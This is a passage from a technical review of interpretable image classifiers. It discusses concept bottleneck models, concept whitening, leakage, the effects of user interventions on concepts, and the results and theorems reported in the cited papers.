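| Mean after max pooling | 0.818 | 0.993 | 0.692 | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.966 |

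The axes in layer 2 are much less pure because such an early layer can detect only simple features. The top images on its "airplane" axis showed white or grey objects on a blue background, and those on the "bed" axis had warm colours. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher for "airplane" than for "bed" in the early layers, but lower in later ones. When the activation was calculated as the maximum instead of the mean after max pooling, the layer-2 "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours. Chen and colleagues present these axes as a way to discover simpler concepts inside a complex one, which is reasonable, but a user who trusted the label "bed" in layer 2 would be misled.

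The high scores in layer 16 come from a fairly easy test. Cropping removes much of the background, and COCO's list of objects doesn't include "sky", so the AUC can't show whether the airplane axis also responds to sky. Bird parts are harder to separate. With 36 concepts from CUB, Barton and colleagues measured an average AUC of 0.67 for CW and 0.77 for a CBM based on the same network. Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage in whitened models with high AUCs, which is possible because the AUC uses only one number from each feature map and the head can use the rest.

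### Permutation importance

An axis can match its concept perfectly and have no effect on the class. The only measure of that effect in Chen and colleagues' paper is permutation importance. They shuffle axis j among the test images, as in the earlier example of a rare concept, but report a ratio of losses instead of a fall in accuracy:

CIⱼ = (loss after shuffling axis j) / (original loss).

The ratio follows *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018). A value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the axis, and a value of 2 means scrambling the axis doubles the loss. The value can fall below 1 if the model uses the axis in the wrong direction, for example by treating a concept as evidence for a class when it is evidence against it.

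To measure a concept's importance for one class, such as "airfield", Chen and colleagues used a loss that gives equal total weight to images in the class and images outside it. With 365 equally common classes, airfields would otherwise make up only 0.3% of the examples, and even a large effect on them would barely change the loss. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, "airplane" was much more important for "airfield" than unrelated concepts, and the same pattern held for "bed" with "bedroom" and "book" with "library". Unrelated pairs, such as "airplane" and "bedroom", had importance scores close to 1.

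These results are sensible and show that the head relied on some of the named axes for classes where it should. But a ratio is hard to compare between classes. If shuffling raises the loss from 0.3 to 0.6 for one class and from 0.9 to 1.2 for another, the increase is the same, but the scores are 2 and 1.33. The score also doesn't show whether adding an airplane makes "airfield" more or less likely, or how the effect compares with the one that the true labels warrant. Fisher and colleagues add that other models may predict equally well while relying on different variables, so a score describes one trained network, not the task.

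Whitening does make permutation importance more trustworthy in one respect. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that shuffling a variable can give misleading importance scores when variables depend on each other. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one creates pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them are unreliable because the training data contained none. In one simulation, five variables had equal effects on the outcome, and two of them were strongly correlated (0.9). Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, while linear models did not.

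Decorrelated axes should produce fewer impossible combinations, but some can remain. Rare concepts that exclude each other are almost uncorrelated, so shuffling can still put both into one image.

Whitening also changes what the score measures. In the airplane and sky example, suppose that a class depends on a₁ alone, so that sky is irrelevant once we know about the airplane. Undoing the whitening gives

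a₁ = 0.89 × axis 1 + 0.45 × axis 2.

A head that predicts the class correctly from the whitened axes must therefore give the "sky" axis half as much weight as the "airplane" axis. Shuffling the sky axis then raises the squared error a quarter as much as shuffling the airplane axis, even though sky has no effect of its own. In the original, correlated activations, sky would have an importance of exactly zero for a linear head with the right weights. This is probably not a serious problem for "airplane" and "bedroom", which are mostly unrelated, but it could be for bird parts.

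### The skin-lesion case

Chen and colleagues also applied CW to 9,058 images of skin lesions to predict whether each lesion was malignant. They chose "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" as the two concepts because the dataset already recorded both. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, was 72.3% with CW and 71.7% without it.

Age had an importance of about 1, so the network made almost no use of that axis. Size was more important than roughly three-quarters of the layer's 512 axes. But axis 76, which had no concept assigned to it, was the most important. To see what it responded to, Chen and colleagues took the 10 images that activated it most and covered small patches of each. The patches that reduced the activation most when covered tended to lie along the border of the lesion.

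Doctors already consider an irregular border an important sign of melanoma. In slides on the method, Chen and colleagues note that doctors rank border above size and size above age. The dataset had no labels for irregular borders, and Rudin told Duke Today (2020) that the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset".

Ten images are weak evidence for what axis 76 means, and Chen and colleagues propose testing it by having a physician label the borders. Still, the case shows what CW can offer. A CBM with only age and size as concepts could have used border information only by leaking it into one of them, whereas here it had a separate axis where the researchers could find it. Because the layer's most important axis was unnamed, the case also shows how easily a class prediction can depend on something outside the concept list.

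### Airplanes and sky

Chen and colleagues themselves doubt that complete decorrelation suits every task, because some concepts, such as airplanes and sky, naturally occur together. They noticed that a photograph of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis in later layers than in early ones, and suggested that the network might be using sky to detect airplanes.

Zhou and Gerych explain how this can happen despite the whitening. CW fits each axis to the average of a concept's example images, and if most of the airplane examples contain sky, that average contains sky too. The illustration from earlier shows how much the choice of examples matters. Keep the correlation of 0.8 and the same W, but suppose that the airplane examples average (1, 1) on a₁ and a₂, because they all show sky, while the sky examples average (0, 1). The best Q is no longer the identity. It turns the axes by 34 degrees,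 and the airplane axis becomes

0.83a₁ + 0.21a₂.

Sky lowered the score on the airplane axis with mirrored examples, but now sky raises it. Both versions have perfectly uncorrelated axes, so both would pass a check for correlations. Cropping the examples, as Chen and colleagues did for the COCO objects, should reduce the problem, but a rectangle around an airplane in flight still contains some sky.

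To fix this, they suggest relaxing the method so that concepts are grouped into broad topics and can be correlated within a topic but not between topics. The covariance matrix would then be block-diagonal instead of the identity. Within a "head colour" topic, "blue crown" and "blue forehead" could keep their natural correlation, but a user would again have two activations that rise and fall together. Barton and colleagues' later variant also groups related concepts, but it keeps every axis at right angles.

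## Third position: keep the links between concepts and model them

Whitening works poorly on "blue crown" and "blue forehead" because most of the correlation between them is real. The third position is that a model should learn such links and use them. A birdwatcher who confirms that a bird has a blue crown also gives the model good evidence that its forehead is blue.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna et al., 2024) gives the example of a yellow warbler whose primary colour the encoder got wrong. If a user sets "yellow primary colour" to 1, an ordinary CBM leaves "yellow crown" unchanged, even though yellow warblers are yellow all over. The stochastic model also raises the probability of "yellow crown", so the correction affects the class prediction both directly and through the crown concept.

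Modeling the links gives a concept an indirect effect on the class, through the other concepts. It doesn't give the concept more control in the sense used so far, which keeps the other activations fixed, but it can make a correction work that otherwise wouldn't. If a sparse head ignores "blue crown" and puts all its weight on "blue forehead", correcting the crown now also updates the forehead, and that changes the class.

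### A joint distribution over the logits

An ordinary encoder gives each concept a single logit. A stochastic CBM instead predicts a normal distribution over all the logits together,

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

μ holds the average logit of each concept. The diagonal of Σ shows how uncertain each logit is, and the other entries show how the uncertainties are related. For example, if the logit for a yellow body is too low, the logit for a yellow crown is probably too low as well. The model draws 100 sets of logits, converts them to hard concepts and averages the head's predictions. Havasi and colleagues do much the same, but their autoregressive encoder took 15 times as long to evaluate on CUB.

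Σ can be the same for every image or different for each one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that a separate Σ for each image worked better on photographs, while a shared one gives users a single table of links to inspect.

Suppose a user corrects a set of concepts S, which moves their logits from μ_S to η′_S. The remaining concepts R then get new average logits:

μ′_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S).

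The size of the change depends on which logit value counts as "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values, but the encoder's logit may already be higher, in which case confirming the concept would lower its logit and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logits that best fit the user's answers within a 99% confidence region, and allow them to move only in the direction of the correction.

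### A two-concept update

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for "yellow primary colour" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Averaged over this distribution, the probabilities of the two concepts are about 30% and 40%.

A user confirms the primary colour. For a single concept, the edge of the 99% region is 2.58 standard deviations from the average, so the logit rises from −1 to 1.58. The crown's average logit becomes

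−0.5 + (0.8 / 1) × 2.58 = 1.56,

and its variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The crown's probability rises from 40% to 81%.

If the head gives each concept a weight of 2 in favour of the yellow warbler, an ordinary CBM with hard concepts gains 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 points on average from this correction. The stochastic model gains another 2 × 0.41 ≈ 0.8 points from the crown.

However, 81% is far too high by the model's own assumptions. The user reported that the concept is present, not that its logit is 1.58, and a present concept can easily have a lower logit. Averaging over all the logits that fit the answer gives the crown a probability of only about 49%. The 2.58 is also the same whether the encoder was nearly right or badly wrong. Park makes a similar criticism, and reports that the first few corrections lowered the accuracy of stochastic CBMs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, correcting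 five random concepts reduced accuracy from about 71% to 67.4%. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also found that early corrections on CIFAR-10 didn't always improve class predictions, but they blamed noisy concept labels, which came from a vision-language model rather than from people.

### Latent classes

Park's alternative, the latent class CBM, avoids this shortcut. It assumes that each image belongs to one of K hidden types, such as "black all over", and that concepts are independent within a type. These latent classes are separate from the classes the model predicts, and they have no labels. The probability of a set of concepts is

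p(c|x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) Πⱼ p(cⱼ|k, x),

where πₖ(x) is the probability that the image belongs to type k. When a user corrects a concept, the model multiplies each πₖ by the probability of that answer under type k, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose there are two equally likely types, and black crowns and black throats each have a probability of 90% in the first and 10% in the second. Confirming a black crown raises the first type's probability from 50% to 90%, which raises the probability of a black throat from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. This update is exact, and it also suits alternatives such as bill shapes, because each option can have its own type.

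Park compared the models by correcting the most uncertain concepts first. The last three columns show class accuracy averaged over the whole series of corrections.

| Model | CUB, after 5 corrections | CUB, average | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 76.8% | 96.0% | 81.9% | 45.2% |
| Stochastic CBM | 87.5% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 48.5% |
| Latent class CBM | 96.9% | 99.3% | 84.5% | 51.0% |

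The gain after five corrections on CUB is very large, but CUB is an unusually favourable test. Park allowed up to 200 latent classes, as many as there are species, and a few answers can narrow down the species, which determines all the other labels. The latent classes don't match species exactly, though. One of Park's examples contained several kinds of black bird, including blackbirds, a crow and a cowbird.

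On CIFAR-10, much of the latent class model's advantage came from an additional loss that trains its head on true concepts, rather than from the links. When Park gave the stochastic model the same loss, its average rose to 84.0%, and without that loss the latent class model fell to 82.7%. The links mattered more on CIFAR-100, where increasing the number of latent classes from one, which means no links, to 10 raised the average from 44.8% to 48.9%.

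### Testing for leakage

A model that links its concepts might have more ways to leak, so Park ran two tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer carry information about the images they are paired with. A model that predicts the class only through its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100.

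| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

The label-free CBM, which passes soft activations to its head, did as well with meaningless concepts as with real ones (64.8%). Its 892 activations probably carried most of the encoder's features regardless of the concepts' names, as random soft concepts did in the digit experiments.

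The second test compares accuracy using the model's own concept predictions with accuracy after revealing every true concept. If the head relies on what the concepts mean, the true values should help. They raised accuracy for the latent class, hard and stochastic models and sharply lowered it for the label-free one. After only 50 random corrections on CIFAR-10, the latent class model's accuracy had risen from 87.7% to 89.9%, while the label-free model's had fallen from 86.7% to 77.8%.

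The latent class model therefore shows no sign of leakage, and modelling links between concepts doesn't seem to cause it. But both tests measure only information about the class, so neither would detect an activation that carries too much information about another concept.

### Energies and graphs

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the links between image, concepts and class jointly. Their model gives each combination an energy, a score that is low when the parts fit together. To make a prediction, it searches for the concepts and class with the lowest total energy. When a user corrects a concept, the model holds that concept fixed and the search adjusts the other concepts and the class.

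This made concept predictions much more accurate. On CUB, the model got all 112 concepts right for 71.3% of the birds, compared with 36.4% for an ordinary CBM, and its concepts stayed more accurate no matter how many a user corrected. But its class accuracy after corrections was lower. Xu, Qin and colleagues explain that their model also compares the image with the class directly, whereas the other models have a strict bottleneck.

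The weights used for prediction show how strong this bypass is. The energy connecting concepts to the class had a weight of 0.01, while the energy connecting the image to the class had a weight of 1. The direct route alone gave 82.5% accuracy on CUB, slightly more than the full model's 81.2%. Later tests found the same weakness. In the robot benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues, an energy-based model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 83.4% when they corrected up to one concept per robot. In Park's runs on CIFAR-100, an energy-based model's accuracy averaged 33.3% over the series of corrections, compared with 37.6% before any corrections. Spreading a correction to other concepts helps little if the class doesn't depend much on any of them.

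In *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025) use a learned network of links instead. The model replaces each concept's activation with a weighted mixture of its own value and its neighbours' values, and repeats this over three layers before passing the results to the head. On CUB, the graph raised class accuracy from 78.5% to 80.0%, but the concept prediction score fell from 70.4 to 68.3. They report that the graph also made interventions more effective, including when they corrected only a small share of the concepts.

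Some of that evidence is weak. For models without concept labels, the intervention adds the average difference between correct and incorrect predictions for the image's true class. Choosing this adjustment requires knowing the true class, which a user correcting a concept wouldn't know.

The mixing also makes individual concepts harder to control, because the model blends a user's correction with the neighbouring values before it reaches the head. Xu, Weng and colleagues found that masking or altering well-connected concepts harmed accuracy less than doing the same to isolated ones, and they present this as robustness. This helps when the encoder makes a mistake, but the neighbours can also partly cancel a deliberate change.

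### Links to unnamed activations

The stochastic and latent class models can't make up for concepts missing from the list. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) adds a residual channel of unnamed activations and includes it in the same normal distribution as the concepts. Correcting a concept then also updates these activations, which might otherwise still reflect the encoder's original mistake.

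With only 22 bird concepts, the stochastic CBM classified species with 49.0% accuracy, and the residual version, which adds unnamed activations, reached 68.2%. Correcting all 22 concepts raised the residual version's accuracy above 90%, compared with 84.9% for a linear head given only the true concept values. The unnamed activations therefore added useful information, and correcting the concepts still improved accuracy.

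A penalty in the training objective for wrong class predictions after all the named concepts have been corrected was essential to this. Without the penalty, a model with 20 unnamed activations still responded to corrections, but one with 500 barely did. The experiments don't separate the benefit of the learned links from that of the penalty, because both versions of the model have the links. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the links between concepts and unnamed activations may be too weak for a correction to change much.

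### Learned links and whitening

Whitening removes the correlation that these models use. If Σ were the identity matrix, the covariance in the two-concept example would be 0 instead of 0.8, and confirming the primary colour would leave the crown at 40%.

However, whitening removes correlation across images, while Σ(x) describes related uncertainties within one image. If every photograph clearly showed the crown and forehead, the two activations would be strongly correlated across photographs, but the encoder would have no uncertainty for a correction to resolve. If the bird's head were in shadow, the encoder would probably be wrong about both parts or neither, so correcting one should change the other.

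A model could in principle whiten its activations across images and still learn how its errors are related within each image. Concept whitening doesn't do this, because it gives each axis a single value rather than a distribution. A user who corrects "blue crown" on a whitened axis has to correct "blue forehead" separately.

### When the links are wrong

A model that uses a user's answer about one concept to update others also spreads the user's mistakes. Park simulated careless users by reversing 20% of their answers on CUB. Average accuracy fell to 83.0% for the hard CBM, 82.7% for the stochastic model and 82.3% for the latent class model, so the advantage of modelling links disappeared. When Park gave the latent class model the users' error rate, its average recovered to 93.7%, because it could discount answers that didn't fit the others. The same information raised the stochastic model's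 average only to 84.0%.

On a set of animal photographs, Marcou and colleagues found that the first few corrections made concept predictions slightly worse overall, even though the corrections were right. This happened with both their own model and the stochastic CBM. They had gone back to using percentiles for corrected logits. Because the encoder was already very accurate on these photographs, many corrections may have lowered a logit that was already high enough. Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed their confidence region to avoid this problem.

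The links may also be false outside the training data. A model trained on CUB's labels, which leave out the few black terns with white underparts, overestimates how reliably the colours of a tern's parts go together. If a user confirms the black crown of a tern with white underparts, the model may raise the probability of black underparts. A clear view of the underparts would limit the error, because adding 2 to a logit of −5 raises the probability only from 0.7% to 4.7%. The risk is greatest when the image is unclear, which is also when users most need the links.

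Some reassurance comes from *TravelingBirds*, a version of CUB in which each species' usual background changes between training and testing. Xu, Qin and colleagues report 58.4% accuracy for their energy-based model, against 51.8% for a joint CBM. But they took the CBM's result from Koh and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning the model, and only the backgrounds changed, not the relationships between bird parts.

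*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reverses a relationship between a concept and the class instead. All the odd digits were green in its training images of handwritten digits, but all the even digits were green in the test images. Every model learned the false connection between colour and parity. After users supplied the true digit, the paper's own model improved the most, reaching about 90% accuracy, because its causal graph kept colour out of the class prediction.

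The same approach could test links between concepts. An experimenter could train a stochastic or latent class CBM on images in which two concepts usually occur together, then test it on images in which they rarely do. If correcting one concept made predictions of the other less accurate, the learned link would be harmful, and a model without links would be safer for that data.

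## Fourth position: allow leakage but keep it apart from the concepts

Purifying the concepts or modelling the links between them can't supply information that the concept list lacks. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that researchers should control leakage rather than eliminate it. His premise is that concept lists are almost always incomplete in practice, because labelling every image with many concepts is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Foundation models can generate long lists automatically, but classifiers built on those lists still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that even these lists are incomplete.

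Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *Position*, a set of slides on the paper, calls leakage the only way to predict accurately from an incomplete list of concepts. A head that receives only pure concepts can't use the information the list leaves out. He also cites user studies in which people cared more about accuracy than interpretability, and concludes that a useful model has to let the missing information reach the head.

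This dispute is partly about words. He counts a residual channel as leakage, even if the named concepts next to it are perfectly pure. Under the narrower definition used so far, leakage is extra information in a *concept's* activation, so the hard model that Havasi and colleagues gave a side-channel is mostly free of it. Both sides agree that some information has to travel outside the concept labels if the list is incomplete, but they disagree about whether the concepts can then keep their control over the class.

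### Hybrid models and concept embeddings

A hybrid CBM is a soft CBM with a residual channel of unnamed activations, which a correction leaves unchanged.

A concept embedding model (CEM) instead gives each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent a concept by two lists of numbers, or embeddings, both computed from the image. One, ĉ⁺, stands for the concept being present, and the other, ĉ⁻, for its being absent. The model also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

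ĉ = pĉ⁺ + (1 − p)ĉ⁻.

If p is 0.1 for "black bill" and a birdwatcher confirms that the bill is black, p becomes 1 and the head receives only ĉ⁺. Since ĉ⁺ is computed from the image, it can still carry information about the rest of the bird. Correcting a concept in a CEM therefore replaces one leaky embedding with another, instead of erasing the leaked information as it would with an ordinary soft concept.

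The table gives class accuracies from the 2022 paper. In the XOR task, the class is positive when exactly one of two concepts is present. The CelebA task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight facial attributes, but the concept list includes only six of the attributes.

| Model | XOR | CUB | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 51.3% | 67.1% | 24.2% |
| Soft CBM | 51.4% | 73.0% | 25.1% |
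| Hybrid CBM | 99.2% | 70.7% | 30.2% |
| CEM | 99.2% | 77.1% | 30.6% |
| Network without concepts | 99.3% | 73.4% | 26.8% |

The XOR column shows that models can also leak when the concept list is complete. Here the leakage made up for a head that was too simple. All the heads were linear, so if each embedding depended only on its own concept, the class score would be a sum of one term per concept. Such a sum can get at most three of the four combinations right, which is 75% accuracy. The CEM reached 99.2%, so it must have stored information about one concept in the other's embedding, or stored the class itself.

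CEMs responded well to corrections, but hybrid CBMs hardly responded. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute part of the difference to RandInt, a training trick that replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time. RandInt made CEMs much more responsive, but it didn't solve the problem in hybrid CBMs.

In the same paper, the CEM's accuracy barely fell when the experimenters entered a few *false* concept values. They present this as robustness to careless users, and suggest that even the wrong embedding carries information about the class. But a user who enters a false value to find out what the prediction depends on would want it to have an effect.

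They also trained models on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then used a simple classifier to predict the other 84 from the bottleneck. The classifier was 94.3% accurate with a CEM and 91.8% accurate with a hybrid. They take this as a sign that the CEM's embeddings are meaningful, although some leakage scores penalise embedding models for holding such information.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Some leaky models respond to corrections and others don't, so Espinosa Zarlenga tries to define harmless leakage, which he calls benign leakage. Suppose each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a residual part Rᵢ that it leaves alone. R stands for all the residual parts together. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

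**Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). Once the true concepts are known, the residual tells us as much about the class as the whole image does.

**Localisation** means that I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ). Given everything else in the bottleneck, the changeable part of concept i adds about as much information about the class as the true label of concept i adds to the other true labels.

In the majority-vote task, the class is positive if at least two of x, y and z are positive, and z is missing from the list of concepts. The obvious benign model has pure activations for x and y and a residual that holds z. It satisfies sufficiency exactly. The listed concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the class, which z removes.

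But this model fails localisation even though none of its information is in the wrong place. The true label of x adds 0.31 bits about the class when only y is known. In the model, the activation for x adds 0.5 bits, because z is also known and x decides the vote whenever y and z disagree. The two sides of the formula differ because only the model's side is conditional on the residual, so the formula suits tasks in which the missing information doesn't interact with the listed concepts. It is still reasonable to require the head to get its information about a concept from the part that users can change.

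Espinosa Zarlenga says the two conditions aren't enough for control, because they describe only the bottleneck and control also depends on the head. A hybrid CBM separates its concepts from its residual channel by design, yet its head may not use the concepts. He claims only that a model with an incomplete concept list needs benign leakage to be both accurate and responsive.

### Training on corrected concepts

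His practical proposal is an extra term in the training objective:

L_int = E[Lʸ(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the bottleneck with every listed concept set to its true value, and Lʸ is the usual class penalty. For each training image, the model makes its ordinary prediction and then a second one with all the concepts corrected, and training penalises mistakes in both. The second prediction needs only one more run of the head, and it added about 10% to a CEM's training time. As the weight on L_int grows, training approaches the independent scheme, in which the head learns from true concepts.

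He proves that minimising L_int leads to sufficiency. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts C and the residual R. The lowest average cross-entropy that any head can reach with these inputs is the remaining uncertainty about the class,

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C).

Training can't change H(Y|C), which depends only on the data, so the encoder can lower the loss only by raising I(Y;R|C). I(Y;R|C) can't exceed I(Y;X|C), and sufficiency means reaching this limit. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough to represent the best prediction, and that the bottleneck contains exactly C and R after a correction.

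The second assumption explains why the method suits some designs better than others. An ordinary soft CBM has no residual part, so a full correction overwrites everything. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), which trained CEMs on simulated corrections, points out that fixing a scalar activation also stops the training signal from reaching the encoder, so L_int can improve only the head. Embeddings and residual channels let the signal through, so the encoder can learn what to store for use after a correction.

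There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions before complicated ones. Suppose a model has to name the species after a user has supplied the true value of "black bill". In the simple solution, the head reads the bill colour from the activation that the user changed, and the encoder stores only the remaining information in the residual. In the more complicated solution, the encoder also stores the bill colour in the residual, and the head learns to read it there. Because this requires more learning for the same result, he expects training to settle on the simple solution.

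His most striking evidence comes from an ordinary network with no concept penalty. He picked 22 neurons near the output, assigned each to a bird concept, and trained the network with L_int, which writes the true labels into those neurons during the second prediction. The network became responsive to corrections, and the 22 neurons came to predict their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although nothing had directly trained them to. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues had seen a similar effect with a related training term in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025).

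An AUC of 0.81 is well below the 0.94 that concept penalties gave on the same birds, so the neurons were rather poor concept detectors. In small datasets, the simplest head may instead be one that ignores the concepts even when they are correct, because a residual channel that has memorised the training images identifies the class by itself. Espinosa Zarlenga expected this problem on SUN, a collection of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images of each. He randomly switched off 75% of the residual activations during training to make the head rely more on the concepts.

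### Birds with 22 concepts

His main tests used only 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, which left 22 concepts. He used the independent CBM, whose head was trained on true labels, as an example of a model with almost no leakage. He compared it with a hybrid CBM that had 500 unnamed activations and was trained with L_int.

| | Independent CBM | Hybrid CBM with L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy before corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
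| Average concept AUC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate and predicted the named concepts about equally well. It also improved as he corrected more concepts. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it was using information that the concept labels didn't contain.

Without L_int, some of the leaky models hardly responded to corrections, including the large hybrid, the jointly trained CBM with logits, the CEM without RandInt and the residual version of a post-hoc CBM. This last model adds a concept layer to an already trained network and lets a second predictor bypass that layer. Adding L_int made all four models responsive. Other leaky models, such as CEMs with RandInt and hybrids with only a few unnamed activations, responded without it.

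L_int rescued the large hybrid, while RandInt had failed to rescue hybrids in 2022, probably because L_int always gives the head a full set of true concepts and RandInt rarely does. If RandInt corrects each of 22 concepts independently with a probability of a quarter, it corrects all of them in about one case in 18 trillion. With RandInt, the head therefore learns mostly from the encoder's own predictions, which add little to what 500 unnamed activations already contain.

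Training with L_int also restored much of the overlap between the hybrid's five largest weights for each species and the independent model's, raising the average from 2.01 to 4.31. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable and not the hybrid.

One answer is that the five largest weights don't show how much the other 517 contribute, because many small weights can together affect the score more than five large ones. The unnamed activations also have no fixed range, whereas the concepts lie between 0 and 1, so a small weight on an unnamed activation can change the score more than a large weight on a concept. The overlap is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent model, but weak evidence about how much of each decision they account for. He accepts that a leaky model only partly explains its predictions,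 but replies that no model can explain them fully from an incomplete list of concepts.

CUB also makes it easy to show that corrections work. Because of the majority vote, each "true" label describes the species and not the photograph, so a correction can give the model information about a tail that isn't visible. Marcou and colleagues found that a linear head can correctly classify about 85% of the birds from the true values of 22 such concepts, so a head trained to use corrections will respond to them.

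The results on other data were similar but less clear. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of its 85 concepts, jointly trained soft CBMs with L_int were more accurate than independent ones before any corrections, but their accuracy dropped when Espinosa Zarlenga began to correct their concepts. These models have no separate residual, so each correction erased some of the leaked information they relied on.

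### Leaked information from unfamiliar images

Preserving leaked information when concepts are corrected creates a different risk. If an image is unlike the training data, the leaked information may be wrong, and correcting the named concepts cannot remove it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They added speckled noise to test photographs and then supplied true concept values. With every concept corrected, an ordinary soft CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because its bottleneck now held only the corrected values. A CEM remained much less accurate on the noisy images because its embeddings were still computed from them.

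Their own design, MixCEM, splits each embedding into a fixed part that is the same for all images and a residual part r(x) that depends on the image:

c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))r⁺(x),

with a matching formula for c⁻. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the model is certain. A confident prediction lets nearly all of the residual through, a prediction of 0.9 lets through about half, and a prediction of 0.5 blocks it. This works because the concept predictions were less certain on noisy images. Training also penalises mistakes made from the fixed parts and the true concepts alone, a stricter forerunner of L_int.

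On clean photographs with an incomplete list of bird concepts, MixCEM and the CEM were equally accurate, at 74.5% and 74.4%. With noise in 5% of the pixels, they fell to 29.7% and 24.1% before any concepts were corrected. MixCEM's main advantage was that corrections on noisy images helped it far more than they helped the CEM. In most tasks, they brought its accuracy close to or above that of a classifier given only the corrected concepts. That accuracy is a sensible minimum for any model, because using the image as well shouldn't make predictions worse for a user who supplies true information.

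MixCEM can still fail if the image is so damaged that the user can't identify the concepts either. It also didn't always recover its full accuracy on noisy images when the concept list was incomplete. In his later defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga calls such safety concerns legitimate, but argues that learning from misleading patterns is a problem for neural networks in general.

### A true correction that makes things worse

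Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then showed that benign leakage can still be harmful. They proved that correcting a concept can increase the average loss by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as we like.

Their proof is a small example with one listed concept C and one hidden factor U, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The target is Y = C + bU, where b > 1. The encoder gets C wrong with a small probability p. Its residual stores Z rather than U itself, where Z is 0 if the *predicted* concept Ĉ equals U and 1 if they differ. The head predicts Y from Z and the concept activation, which together let it recover U.

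Suppose b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, so the right answer is 1, but the encoder predicts that C is 0.

| | Concept activation | Residual Z | U as the head recovers it | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 100 |

The head needed the encoder's mistaken concept value to decode U from the residual. Correcting the concept changed that value but left the residual the same, so the head decoded the wrong value of U. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, correcting the concept in every case raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. In general, the increase is (b² − 1)p.

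In this example, localisation holds exactly, because the true concept provides 1 bit about Y and so does the activation once Z is known. The residual falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1, and this shortfall approaches zero as p does. We can keep the harm as high as we like while p shrinks by making b large enough. The harm doesn't depend on the shortfall. If the residual also recorded whether the encoder had got C wrong, both conditions would hold exactly, and a correction would still make the best head decode the wrong U.

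The example works because localisation compares only *amounts* of information. The activation provides the right number of bits about Y, but many of them concern U. Decorrelating the residual from the concept would not help either, since Ĉ and Z are already independent.

The increase in squared error is less serious than "any amount" suggests, though. The error grows without limit because Y does, and the increase is always less than 4p times the variance of Y. The share of wrong predictions doesn't change, because the head errs in exactly the cases where the encoder did, both before and after the correction. But a head that predicts probabilities would assign probability 1 to the wrong U in those cases, so its cross-entropy would be infinite.

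The theorem also doesn't count against L_int. The example has only one concept, so correcting it is a full correction, and L_int would penalise the result directly. An encoder trained with L_int could store U in the residual, which would reduce the loss after correction to zero. The proof therefore refutes the idea that sufficiency and localisation guarantee safe corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga had already said that no property of the bottleneck could guarantee them without considering the head, so the theorem makes his caveat precise more than it overturns his argument.

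The theorem assumes that the residual stays fixed during a correction. In the model of Marcou and colleagues, corrections also update the residual, which could in principle prevent the harm. If the encoder can determine from an image that U is 0 but cannot determine C, then Z always equals Ĉ, and changing one should change the other. If U is 1, they always differ. Their model computes a separate covariance matrix for each image, so it can represent both cases. In a matrix shared by all images, the positive and negative covariances would average to zero.

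### Harm on the way to a full correction

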